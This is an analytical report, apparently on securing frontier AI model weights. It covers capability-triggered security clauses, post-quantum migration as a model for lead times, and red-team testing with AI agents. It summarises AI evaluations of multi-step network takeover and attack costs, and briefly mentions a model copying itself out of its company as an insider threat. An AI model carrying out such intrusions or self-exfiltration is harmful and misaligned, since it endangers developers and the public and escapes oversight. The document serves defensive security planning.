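### Four clauses that move with attackers

The model clause for OC3 already contains the simplest index, since it gives each attacker the best AI tools it could obtain at the date of assessment. Nobody has to amend the clause when tools improve. But a developer could fall out of compliance on the day a rival releases a model and not find out until its next assessment. One more sentence would help:

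> When a more capable AI tool becomes available to an attacker described in the annex, the developer has 60 days to test whether its protections still stop that attacker, and must report the result to its auditor.

A trigger table is more predictable, because it specifies in advance which test results lead to which protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues for something close to this, a measurable security threshold to go with every risk threshold. It gives one developer a score of zero on this point. That developer had promised to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", and "eventually" is not something an auditor can check. A clause would read:

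> When any developer's model passes a test in the trigger table at or below the stated cost, the developer must have the protections listed beside that test in place by the date the attackers in the annex are likely to have a comparable model.

A third design requires a margin, with protection one level above the present threat:

> The developer must meet the security level one above the level that corresponds to the most capable attacker it has to stop.

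A developer worried about OC3 gangs would then need SL4. An OC4 operation in 2024 had 20 times the labour of an OC3 group, so a gang's effective labour would have to double 4.3 times to use up the margin. That would take just under three years if it doubled every eight months, or about 20 months if it doubled every 4.7 months. Both doubling times come from the Institute's estimates of task length, which may not translate directly into labour. The margin is expensive, and there is no level above SL5.

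Two published proposals would build different kinds of margin. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls on companies to commit to "differential security", a stronger default standard for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model, which limits the expense to a few models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. Nevo is the first author of RAND's report on securing weights, and so knows how far away SL5 was in 2024.

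The last of the four is an expiry date, as in NIST's tables:

> This edition's attacker profiles expire 12 months after publication. If no new edition is in force by then, the developer must meet the next higher security level until one is.

The second sentence matters most because its stricter default gives the company a reason to finish the reassessment on time. If an expired requirement lapsed instead, a company could escape it by delaying the replacement. An expiry date doesn't determine how strong the new protections should be, so it works best alongside one of the other designs.

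### Anthropic's required argument

A policy can also drop the fixed level and require the developer to argue that its security is good enough. Anthropic does this in the industry-wide recommendations in version 3.4 of its policy. It recommends that developers of models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but adds that "it depends on the capabilities of the strongest and most plausible threat actors" outside a credible system of governance.

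SL4 is therefore an estimate of the security a developer will need to make the argument. If AI agents enabled a criminal group to defeat SL4, a developer at SL4 could no longer make the argument.

The required level of protection can also fall. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic states that developers and other actors bound by a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. This is somewhat reasonable, since a thief that would guard the model and use it responsibly adds little to the risk of catastrophe. But states that sign agreements still spy on one another, and a stolen copy may not stay with the original thief. A developer relying on this exception would have to show that the regime covers how its members treat models they have stolen.

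Anthropic reached this position after trying an approach closer to triggers. Its first policy used prespecified tests with a sixfold buffer, which required the tests to flag a model well before it became dangerous. In October 2024, the company replaced these tests with a general argument that its models were far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. It dropped the buffer because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Both problems are good reasons to distrust a trigger table that nobody maintains.

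Anthropic concedes the main weakness of arguments, that people may disagree widely about what a good one looks like. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but for now its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its risk reports. The SL4 passage is also only a recommendation. GovAI explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic itself to security of that strength, and that the 2026 rewrite moved this to the list for the whole industry.

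A clause for an individual developer could use the argument as the main requirement and a trigger as the thing that reopens it:

> Before using a model above the capability threshold, the developer must give its auditor a written argument, with evidence, that no attacker listed in the annex could steal the weights. The argument lapses 90 days after any trigger is met, unless the auditor accepts a revised one.

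### A trigger table through two releases

In the illustrative table below, every cost is an expected cost per success, including failed attempts. The attacker is an OC3 group with $1 million. The tests use versions of the models that don't refuse, and the theft test runs on a defended copy of the developer's network with dummy weights.

| Trigger | Test result | What $1 million buys | Protection required |
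|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trigger met | | SL3 |
| 1 | A working exploit for an unknown flaw costs $100,000 or less | 10 exploits | SL3 with four independent security layers |
| 2 | The same exploit costs $10,000 or less | 100 exploits | Also SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data and its confidential computing |
| 3 | A complete remote theft costs $1 million or less | 1 theft | All of SL4 except measures against break-ins and spies |

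Trigger 3 leaves out guards and some staff vetting because a test of remote hacking provides no evidence about them.

Suppose a leading company releases two models to selected customers, six months apart, and criminals get something similar nine months after each release. Suppose also that the cost of a given attack falls tenfold in a year, as Irregular suggested it might. Over nine months, the cost would fall to 18% of its original level (10^(−9/12)).

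| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected customers | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Criminals have a similar model | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| Cost of an exploit at release | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of an exploit when criminals have the model | $8,900 | $890 |
| Cost of a complete theft at release | No success | $4 million |
| Cost of a complete theft when criminals have the model | Unknown | $710,000 |
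| Trigger met at release prices | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger met at the later prices | 2 | 3 |

The delay gives the developer time, but the attack gets cheaper during it. If the developer used release prices, it would prepare for the wrong trigger both times. It should use the later prices instead. It would then learn in January that it needs the protections for trigger 2 by October, and in July that it needs those for trigger 3 by the following April.

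The result isn't very sensitive to the delay. If criminals got the second model after six months instead of nine, they would have it in January 2028, but a theft would still cost them about $1.3 million. The cost would fall to $1 million in early February, so the deadline would come about two months earlier.

There is no delay for insiders, because employees often use a model before its release. The second model's $5,000 exploit is within the model clause's $10,000 budget for an insider. The table therefore needs a separate insider deadline, the day staff get access. The same applies to the model itself, since Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat.

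"No success" in the first model's column also needs care, because a few failures are weak evidence. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. If each attempt costs c, that many attempts cost about 3c/p, which is three times the expected cost of one success, c/p. So a tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that a success costs more than some amount has to spend about three times that amount without succeeding.

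The tester would spend about $3 million to rule out trigger 3 at release prices. Ruling it out for October 2027, when the same attack will be cheaper, would require showing that the attack costs more than $5.6 million in January, which takes about $17 million of failed attempts. A cheaper method is to test each step of the theft separately and multiply the chances of success, but the result is misleading if one weakness opens several steps at once.

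Murray and colleagues object to if-then rules of this kind in general. Such rules set protections directly from a test result without measuring the risk, so nobody can say how much the protections reduce it or whether they are enough. They prefer thresholds based on expected harm. A cost-based table partly answers this objection because it at least compares the cost of the attack with what the attacker can afford. Expected harm would be a better basis if anybody could estimate it reliably, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates are too uncertain for that.

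### Tests that stop measuring

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests useless. Slater has an interest in saying so because he sells AI-based security testing, but Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 similarly warns that tests meant to be challenging for years saturate in months.

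Test saturation is a problem when a trigger should detect a danger that is harder than anything in the test. For example, a set of exercises whose hardest task takes an expert 12 hours can't show when models become able to carry out a theft that takes weeks. Saturation doesn't affect triggers that have already fired.

Cost per success is a better measure than the pass rate because it can keep falling after a model succeeds every time, when the pass rate can't rise any further. Testing against current products instead of stored exercises also helps, because the test gets harder as vendors fix flaws. Irregular launched a benchmark of this more realistic kind in June 2026, and according to The Next Web, Wiz and Vals AI are building rivals. Slater thinks the field is still very far from measuring what a model could do in a real environment.

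Someone will still have to replace the tests, and scores from the new tests won't be directly comparable with earlier ones. Testers can link the two sets of scores by running both the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Lenstra and Verheul did a similar check on their RSA figures. They based the figures on a 512-bit key that researchers broke in 1999, then confirmed that results from 1988 and 1994 would have given much the same answer.

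The policy should also specify what happens if nobody replaces a saturated test in time. A safe rule is to count the trigger as met six months after any model passes 90% of the test, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a harder test.

### Who decides that a trigger has fired

A developer that runs its own capability tests has a conflict of interest, because the results can cost it money. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

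Developers can also adjust the trigger. In July 2026, version 3.4 changed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company clarified that steady overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily distinguish an honest clarification from a company moving a threshold it is about to meet.

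One remedy is to restrict changes to a trigger's wording once a model comes close to meeting it, for instance when an attack costs less than ten times the trigger price. After that, the developer could make the trigger stricter but would need its auditor's consent to relax it.

An outside tester should also run the trigger test every time. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. But the company has to bring in these reviewers only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when its oversight trust asks.

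Governments may be better placed than developers to judge when criminals have obtained a comparable tool, because developers lack access to classified intelligence about threats, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The Next Web reported in July that American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the abilities of leading models. If the results stay secret, the public can't check whether a trigger has been met. The agency could publish the required level and its date without the test details, much as the nuclear regulator publishes its rule but restricts the numbers.

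### Which model counts

A developer's capability thresholds depend on its own models because the thresholds measure what a thief would gain by stealing those models, but a trigger based on attackers' tools has to cover every developer's models. If OpenAI's newest model makes exploits easier to develop, a gang may use a similar model against Google, which would then need stronger protections even if its own models hadn't changed. Developers therefore have to share their test results, since a company that relies only on its own tests will miss some relevant results.

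Developers will dispute whether unreleased models belong in the table, but Wiener's five-year-old machine is a good argument for including them. The nine months in the example are counted from a model's release, but a company may use a model internally for some time before that. Thiergart and colleagues expect leading models to provide more value through internal research than through customers. If testers wait for the release, they lose part of the warning time.

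A trigger that compares each new model with last year's might never fire, because each step may seem small even though the steps add up. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, where it suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. An attacker index should also use a fixed starting point, such as RAND's attackers of 2024, as Lenstra and Verheul did by always counting from 1982.

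### Requirements that nobody can build yet

An index of attacker capability can rise faster than engineers can build the protections it requires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that confidential computing, a main part of SL4, was not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The paper proposes a "secure weight module", which is not yet available to buy. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside, with only a minimal connection to the outside.

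SL5 has more gaps of this kind. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that RAND's list includes hardware that did not exist when RAND wrote it. RAND also wants software to come only from the developer or from extremely reliable suppliers, but researchers at a leading company use a very long list of programs from elsewhere. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's rewrite, has said SL5 isn't currently possible.

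People tend to change rules that are impossible to meet. To make this less likely, the table can include an early trigger that requires the developer to start building a protection and a later one that requires it to be finished. If a protection takes two years to build and attack costs fall tenfold a year, work has to start when the attack costs 100 times the final trigger price, which is $100 million for the complete theft in the example. No tester will spend three times that amount on failed attempts, so the early trigger has to rely on estimates from the attack's separate steps.

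### When a requirement may fall

A policy needs some way to correct triggers that turn out to be too cautious. Anthropic's first policy required a higher safety standard once a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help reached a certain level. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability did not justify the ASL-3 standard at the levels it had first considered, and kept the ability only as a checkpoint that prompts more tests.

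Attackers don't lose abilities, because a gang that has downloaded a model can keep it. The measured cost of an attack can still rise if defenders fix most of the flaws that AI can find, and that is a legitimate reason to lower a requirement. But measured costs will vary from one test to the next, and a developer can't keep adding and removing security layers each time the result crosses a threshold. The table should therefore set one price at which a protection becomes mandatory and a higher one at which it can be dropped. For example, a protection could become mandatory when an exploit costs $10,000 and stay mandatory until two tests in a row, six months apart, put the cost above $50,000.

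The value of the weights can also fall. Lenstra and Verheul let users choose how many years their data would need protection, and a model's weights similarly need protection only while a thief would gain something from them. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a developer can reasonably move the old weights to a lower security level. It should first check that attackers can't use the old model's servers to reach the systems that hold the new one.

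## Planning protections that take years to build, with post-quantum migration as a model

An early trigger helps only if it leaves the developer enough time to finish building the protection. Lead time, the time between deciding on a protection and having it working, can be years at the higher security levels. Cryptographers have faced the same problem since they realised that a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Their answer is post-quantum migration, which means replacing that encryption before such a computer exists.

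### Recording now and decrypting later

Most private connections on the internet start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. It relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on other problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer.

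Eavesdroppers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Better encryption in 2035 will therefore not protect a message recorded in 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

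Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration takes, and z the number of years until the attack is possible. It is already too late to protect everything if

x + y > z.

The left side adds x and y because the company sends its last message under the old encryption y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another x years. The table uses invented figures, with a five-year migration and an attack ten years away.

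| Data | x | x + y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 3 | 8 | Two years to spare |
| Product plans | 7 | 12 | Attackers can read messages sent from year 3 to year 5 while they still matter |
| Medical records | 25 | 30 | The same is true of everything sent in the next five years, and of anything recorded in the past 15 |

Whether a migration is too late is therefore a matter of degree. A message sent with the old encryption t years from now is at risk if t + x > z, so a company that moved its product plans to new encryption in three years instead of five would lose none of them.

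Digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or a piece of software, are usually less urgent to migrate. A forger needs the quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, so x is close to zero and the migration only has to finish before the attack becomes possible. Equipment with the signature check built into a chip is an exception, because it will accept the old signatures for as long as it stays in use.

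### From an inequality to dates

Nobody knows z, so governments have set migration dates without waiting for a reliable forecast. They first needed replacement algorithms. NIST began evaluating candidates in 2016, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page by NCCoE, the NIST centre that helps organisations migrate. NIST released the first three standards in August 2024 and encouraged administrators to start using them as soon as possible (NIST, 2024). Developing the replacement therefore took eight years before most organisations could begin installing it.

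NIST's draft timetable, published in November 2024, would have disallowed all the old public-key algorithms after 2035. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026 and sets out which old standards must be replaced and by what. Dille (2026), in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, describes the final version as aligned with an executive order that President Trump had signed in June.

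That order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, but Matishak and Martin report that the most valuable and sensitive systems must migrate the encryption that sets up keys by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Putting key setup first fits Mosca's reasoning, since recorded traffic is the more urgent problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moves the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which seems to be a simplification.

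The NSA sets separate rules for national security systems, which handle classified and military information.

| Organisation | Requirement or plan | Date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Three post-quantum standards | August 2024 | In force; NIST remains confident in them |
| NIST | Transition timetable | October 2026 | Final |
| White House | Key-setting encryption in high-value federal systems | 2030 | In force since June |
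| White House | Signatures in the same systems | 2031 | In force since June |
| White House | All federal systems | 2035 | In force since June |
| NSA | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | About to take effect |
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 | Announced before the December warnings |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own migrations | First half of 2027 | Brought forward from "several years out" |

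The NSA's purchasing rule is the most useful precedent for AI security. Replacing old equipment takes years, and the task grows if organisations keep buying more of it. The NSA warns that buyers who omit quantum-resistant protection now may have to pay for new hardware later.

### How AI moved the dates

The last row of the table changed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they judged that the public faced no immediate threat.

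Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA disclosed that American AI companies had found problems in cryptography currently in use, but it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 6 December, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies had confirmed that their findings were behind the warning.

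Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many readers confused the undisclosed findings with research on lattices that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattices are the family of mathematical problems behind two of NIST's new standards. The undisclosed findings concern cryptography that organisations already use and don't affect the standards replacing it.

The main change for planners is that z no longer depends only on progress in building quantum computers. Outsiders can follow that progress to some extent, because the machines are large and their makers tend to announce records. But an AI model can find a mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers without anyone outside the laboratory knowing. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details of the December findings are sworn to secrecy, so most organisations have to plan without those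 details. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it and other cryptographers should re-evaluate their projections.

When z is this uncertain, the safest response is to reduce y, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Their new deadline is less than seven months after the announcement, and they expect critical systems to finish sooner. A lead time of "several years" evidently reflected priorities as well as engineering. But seven months is plausible only because NIST had already spent eight years choosing and testing the replacement algorithms. The deadline is also still a plan, and both companies are young, with fairly modern systems. An agency with decades-old equipment that nobody can update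 has fewer options. For such systems, the NSA suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap.

In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the government's guidance. They called for migration "as soon as possible" but set no shared deadline.

### The inequality for model weights

Mosca's inequality applies directly to weights in one case, when developers send them encrypted between data centres, because a state that taps the cable can keep the recording to decrypt later. Suppose a stolen model would stay dangerous for three years and its developer finishes post-quantum migration in June 2027. The last transfer under the old encryption then needs protection until June 2030. Weights are easier to protect in this respect than medical records, because they stay sensitive for years instead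 of decades.

Most thefts would involve breaking into a guarded system, and there the calculation changes. A gang that becomes capable enough in 2028 can't go back and break into the servers of 2026. It can steal weights only between the date it becomes capable enough (z) and the date the stronger protection is ready (y). The developer is therefore late if

y > z.

Here x is how long a stolen model stays dangerous. It no longer affects the deadline for the developer's newest models, but it determines how long the public bears the consequences of a late start. If the last theft happens just before the protection is ready, the danger lasts until x + y.

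Applying this to a developer at SL3 that needs SL4 requires an estimate of when criminals will reach OC4. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covers a June 2026 statement by allied intelligence agencies that the timeline "is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies gave organisations a similar warning in August. Neither warning includes a date for OC4, so the estimate below relies on figures from earlier sections.

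AI closes the labour gap between OC3 and OC4 in 20 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months, or in 35 months if it is eight. If we count from the end of 2024, when the faster trend begins, and add the nine-month delay from the trigger example, an OC3 gang reaches OC4's 2024 level in about May 2027 or August 2028, five or 20 months after December 2026. The estimate is rough and covers only hacking labour.

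The other figures in the table are assumptions. A company whose servers already support confidential computing might build SL4 in a year, while one that has to order new hardware might need two and a half.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until criminals reach OC4 in hacking (z) | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Months to build SL4 (y) | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Months a stolen model stays dangerous (x) | 12 | 24 | 36 |
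| Months without adequate protection (y − z) | None, with 8 to spare | 9 | 25 |
| Latest safe date to start building | August 2027 | March 2026 | November 2024 |
| End of danger from the last theft (x + y) | No theft | September 2030 | June 2032 |

Mosca's original inequality would give the wrong answer in the favourable case. Because 12 plus 12 months is more than 20, the developer would count as late, even though SL4 will be ready eight months before the criminals are.

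The latest safe start varies by almost three years, too much for a precise schedule. But a developer that waits for better evidence is assuming the favourable column is correct, since in the other two it should have started already. It has little influence over x or z, but if it could cut y to six months, the period without adequate protection would disappear in the first two columns and shrink to one month in the third.

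### Preparing SL5 before anyone needs it

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, takes this approach. It wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. Under what the Task Force calls "optionality," companies do the slow work in advance and postpone the decision to operate under the most burdensome rules.

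The first draft, dated March 2026, therefore covers only what a company must plan years ahead, mainly facilities, hardware and workforce. Thiergart and colleagues' updated edition from June has 43 controls.

| Area | Examples from the draft | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, almost no windows, shielding against leaked radio signals | Builders need to include the shielding during construction |
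| AI chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering | Chip makers must add these features before they finalise a design |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting; only people at the top level may enter secure areas unescorted, always in pairs | Vetting takes time, and private companies may need the government's help |
| Network | Isolated enclaves for the weights, each in a single building, with bulk transfers on encrypted physical media | The company may have to change how and where it trains models |
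| Incoming data | Isolation of all outside data until the company has screened it for attacks on AI models | Nobody has a reliable way to detect such attacks |

Companies can predict some of these lead times better than others. A builder can commit to a completion date, but a chip maker decides what goes into its next product, and an AI company that asks for a protection after the design is complete has to wait for the product after that. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. For the last row, y is unknown because the screening depends on a research breakthrough that may not come.

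The network rules could also force companies to decide early how they will train models. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, but the draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, so a company might have to carry data between buildings on physical drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an open question and concede that such training may be infeasible. Discovering this late would be expensive for a company that had already built five medium-sized data centres instead of one large one.

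SL5 also needs a different z, because the attackers it is meant to stop, the most capable states, already exist. The relevant date is when a company has a model valuable enough to attract their best operations. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one to two years from building its own successor. If the second estimate is right, a model that valuable will arrive between early 2027 and early 2028, before or just as SL5 becomes possible. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, AI research will probably reach the automation thresholds before anyone achieves SL5.

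### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes that the US government pay for much of the slow work. Nevo's central claim is that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. Under the proposal, the White House would lead a two- to three-year programme covering software, hardware, staff and buildings.

For buildings, agencies would start by studying feasibility, including whether existing sites could be converted. They would then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. Engineers could test designs there, and in an emergency the government could move in a model that was found to be critical only after training. The last step would be full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and operate in partnership with companies.

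The pilots are probably the best part of the plan because they shorten y for the most urgent case. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, so a small secure site could be ready years before a large one. That site would not prevent theft during training, but it could protect the model once training is finished.

Nevo argues that creating the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use the tools immediately. This is mostly right for research and prototypes, but less convincing for full-scale data centres, which would compete with ordinary ones for chips, power and engineers.

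An option can also go unused. Companies could have started switching to NIST's new encryption in August 2024, yet more than two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still planned to take several more years. They sped up after their own models found weaknesses. If a criminal or a foreign state had found the weaknesses first, the companies might have had no warning. An option that takes six months to activate therefore needs a trigger that fires at least six months before the danger, and someone with the authority to act on it.

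### Where the comparison breaks down

Quantum computing threatens public-key encryption mainly through one event, the arrival of a machine large enough to run Shor's algorithm. AI-assisted attackers, by contrast, improve at different skills at different speeds. They may become able to find zero-days at scale in 2027, to deceive employees reliably in 2028, and to defeat hardware protections much later or never. A single z for "criminals reach OC4" hides these differences, so a developer should estimate separately when attackers could defeat each protection it relies on, starting with the protections that take longest to replace.

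Cryptographers also know what to install. An organisation can list where it uses the old algorithms, replace them and check that it has finished. A company cannot reach SL4 or SL5 in the same way, because it could meet every listed requirement and still leave a flaw that lets a thief in.

However, AI has weakened this contrast in 2026. In July, researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The lattice results of November are not a practical attack, but Otto reports that they left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of two of NIST's standards. Both standards belong to the same mathematical family, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that the backup from a different family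 for exchanging keys is still unfinished. Security staff increasingly aim for "crypto-agility", the ability to replace any algorithm without disrupting the business. AI companies could similarly design secure data centres so that they can replace one layer of protection without rebuilding the rest.

Model weights also lose value as newer models appear, whereas a medical record stays sensitive for a lifetime, whatever other records exist. This helps the developer, since a model might be obsolete before criminals are able to steal it. But it doesn't give the developer more time to build SL4, because by then a newer and probably more dangerous model will be in the same buildings and on the same kind of chips.

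### A clause for long lead times

A security requirement can incorporate both the NSA's rule on purchases and the calculation for weights:

> For each protection in the next security level, the annex must give an estimated lead time and the earliest plausible date by which the attackers listed there could defeat the present protections without it. The developer must start work early enough to finish by that date, or immediately if that is no longer possible. From 1 July 2027, the developer must not order AI chips or servers, or commission a data centre, for models above the capability threshold unless the equipment or building can support the next security level without being replaced. If no supplier offers such equipment, the developer must give its auditor evidence that it has asked suppliers for some.

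The rule uses the earliest plausible date because leaving the weights vulnerable for a year is worse than tying up money a year too soon. But a sufficiently pessimistic forecaster could make every protection urgent, so the auditor should ask for the reasoning behind each date, and the developer should complete the cheap early steps, such as designs, supplier agreements and staff vetting, before it commits to construction.

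Requiring every leading AI developer to ask its suppliers for tamper-resistant memory, and to keep a record of the request, would give chip makers a reason to act. A single company may have little influence over a supplier with more orders than it can fill. If all the leading developers made the same request, the supplier would know the size of the market before it settled its next design.

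## Testing defences with red teams that use current AI tools

Once a developer has built the protections for a tier, it needs evidence that they work. It usually gets this from a red team, a group it authorises to attack its systems. If the team reaches the model weights, the protections have failed. Otherwise, the developer has learned only that this team did not get through with the tools, time and access it had.

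A red team that works without AI agents tests a system against criminals who work without them, and such criminals are becoming less common. A system could pass this test and still be vulnerable to a gang whose agents search far more code than the testers did.

### What RAND asks for at SL3

RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, the company's own security staff must continuously try to break in, somebody must test the physical security, and an elite outside team must attack the system. That team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee credentials to imitate an insider, and almost any other access it requests. It focuses on the interface to the weights and the login system. Reviewers test each of the two security layers separately, and RAND counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole system.

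This generous access is sensible because repeating whole attacks would cost too much. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an OC3 operation has less than a 20% chance of success, RAND's lowest feasibility band. It would need 14 independent operations to fail, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. At $1 million and six months each, the operations would cost $14 million and take seven years if run one after another. A team that starts with the code and an employee's login can skip much of that work.

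RAND's red-team requirement is too vague to ensure that defences are tested against attackers who use AI. "Substantial funding" could mean $50,000 or $5 million. RAND asks for a team that can simulate an attacker "with the relevant capabilities", which should by now include AI agents, but a developer could hire excellent people who don't use agents and still claim to comply. The requirement should therefore specify the models, which of their safeguards are turned off, the computing budget, the number of agents working at once, and when to repeat the test. It should also bring forward one measure from SL4, automated attempts to steal the weights, because agents make these much cheaper.

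### How the budget changes the result

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so these attempts did not reach the limit of what it could do.

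In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million could therefore report that the attack almost never works.

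With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even at $60, an OC3 group's $1 million would pay for more than 16,000 attempts, so a red team that makes 50 has tried only a small fraction of what the group could afford. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cost more to run.

AISI suggests using cost per success to choose the token limit for each attempt. As the limit increases, this cost falls while longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. A red team could set its limit near the point where the cost is lowest and make as many attempts as the attacker's total budget allows. The team can't calculate cost per success if no attempt on the real target succeeds, so it should first find the best limit on similar but easier targets.

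The software that runs the model also matters. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the study of Stanford's ARTEMIS agent, tested six existing agents on the same university network. Agents such as Codex and CyAgent did worse than most of the professionals, but ARTEMIS, which directs several sub-agents, did not. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, while a professional costs $60. But agents raised more false alarms than people and struggled with graphical interfaces, so a good red team still needs people.

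An exercise in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* is closer to what an SL3 test needs. Over two weeks, staff attacked a separate copy of AISI's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. They tried three methods:

- A model read the source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers had to spend so long weeding out the exaggerated ones that it took the most human time of the three.
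- An agent worked alone on the copy.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

The second and third methods both revealed a five-step way for one user to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, a small fraction of the $10,000 that the model clause allows an insider. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agent's activity, though a more advanced one detected some. The exercise shows that a test with an insider's access can find serious flaws cheaply, although AISI's platform is not an SL3 store for weights.

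Neither study compared an elite team using agents with an equally good team without them, so neither shows how much agents would help the kind of team RAND has in mind.

### How soon to test again

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded twice as often on "The Last Ones" and completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. With so few attempts, some of the difference could be luck. Still, a developer that retests only when a model with a new name comes out could miss a real improvement.

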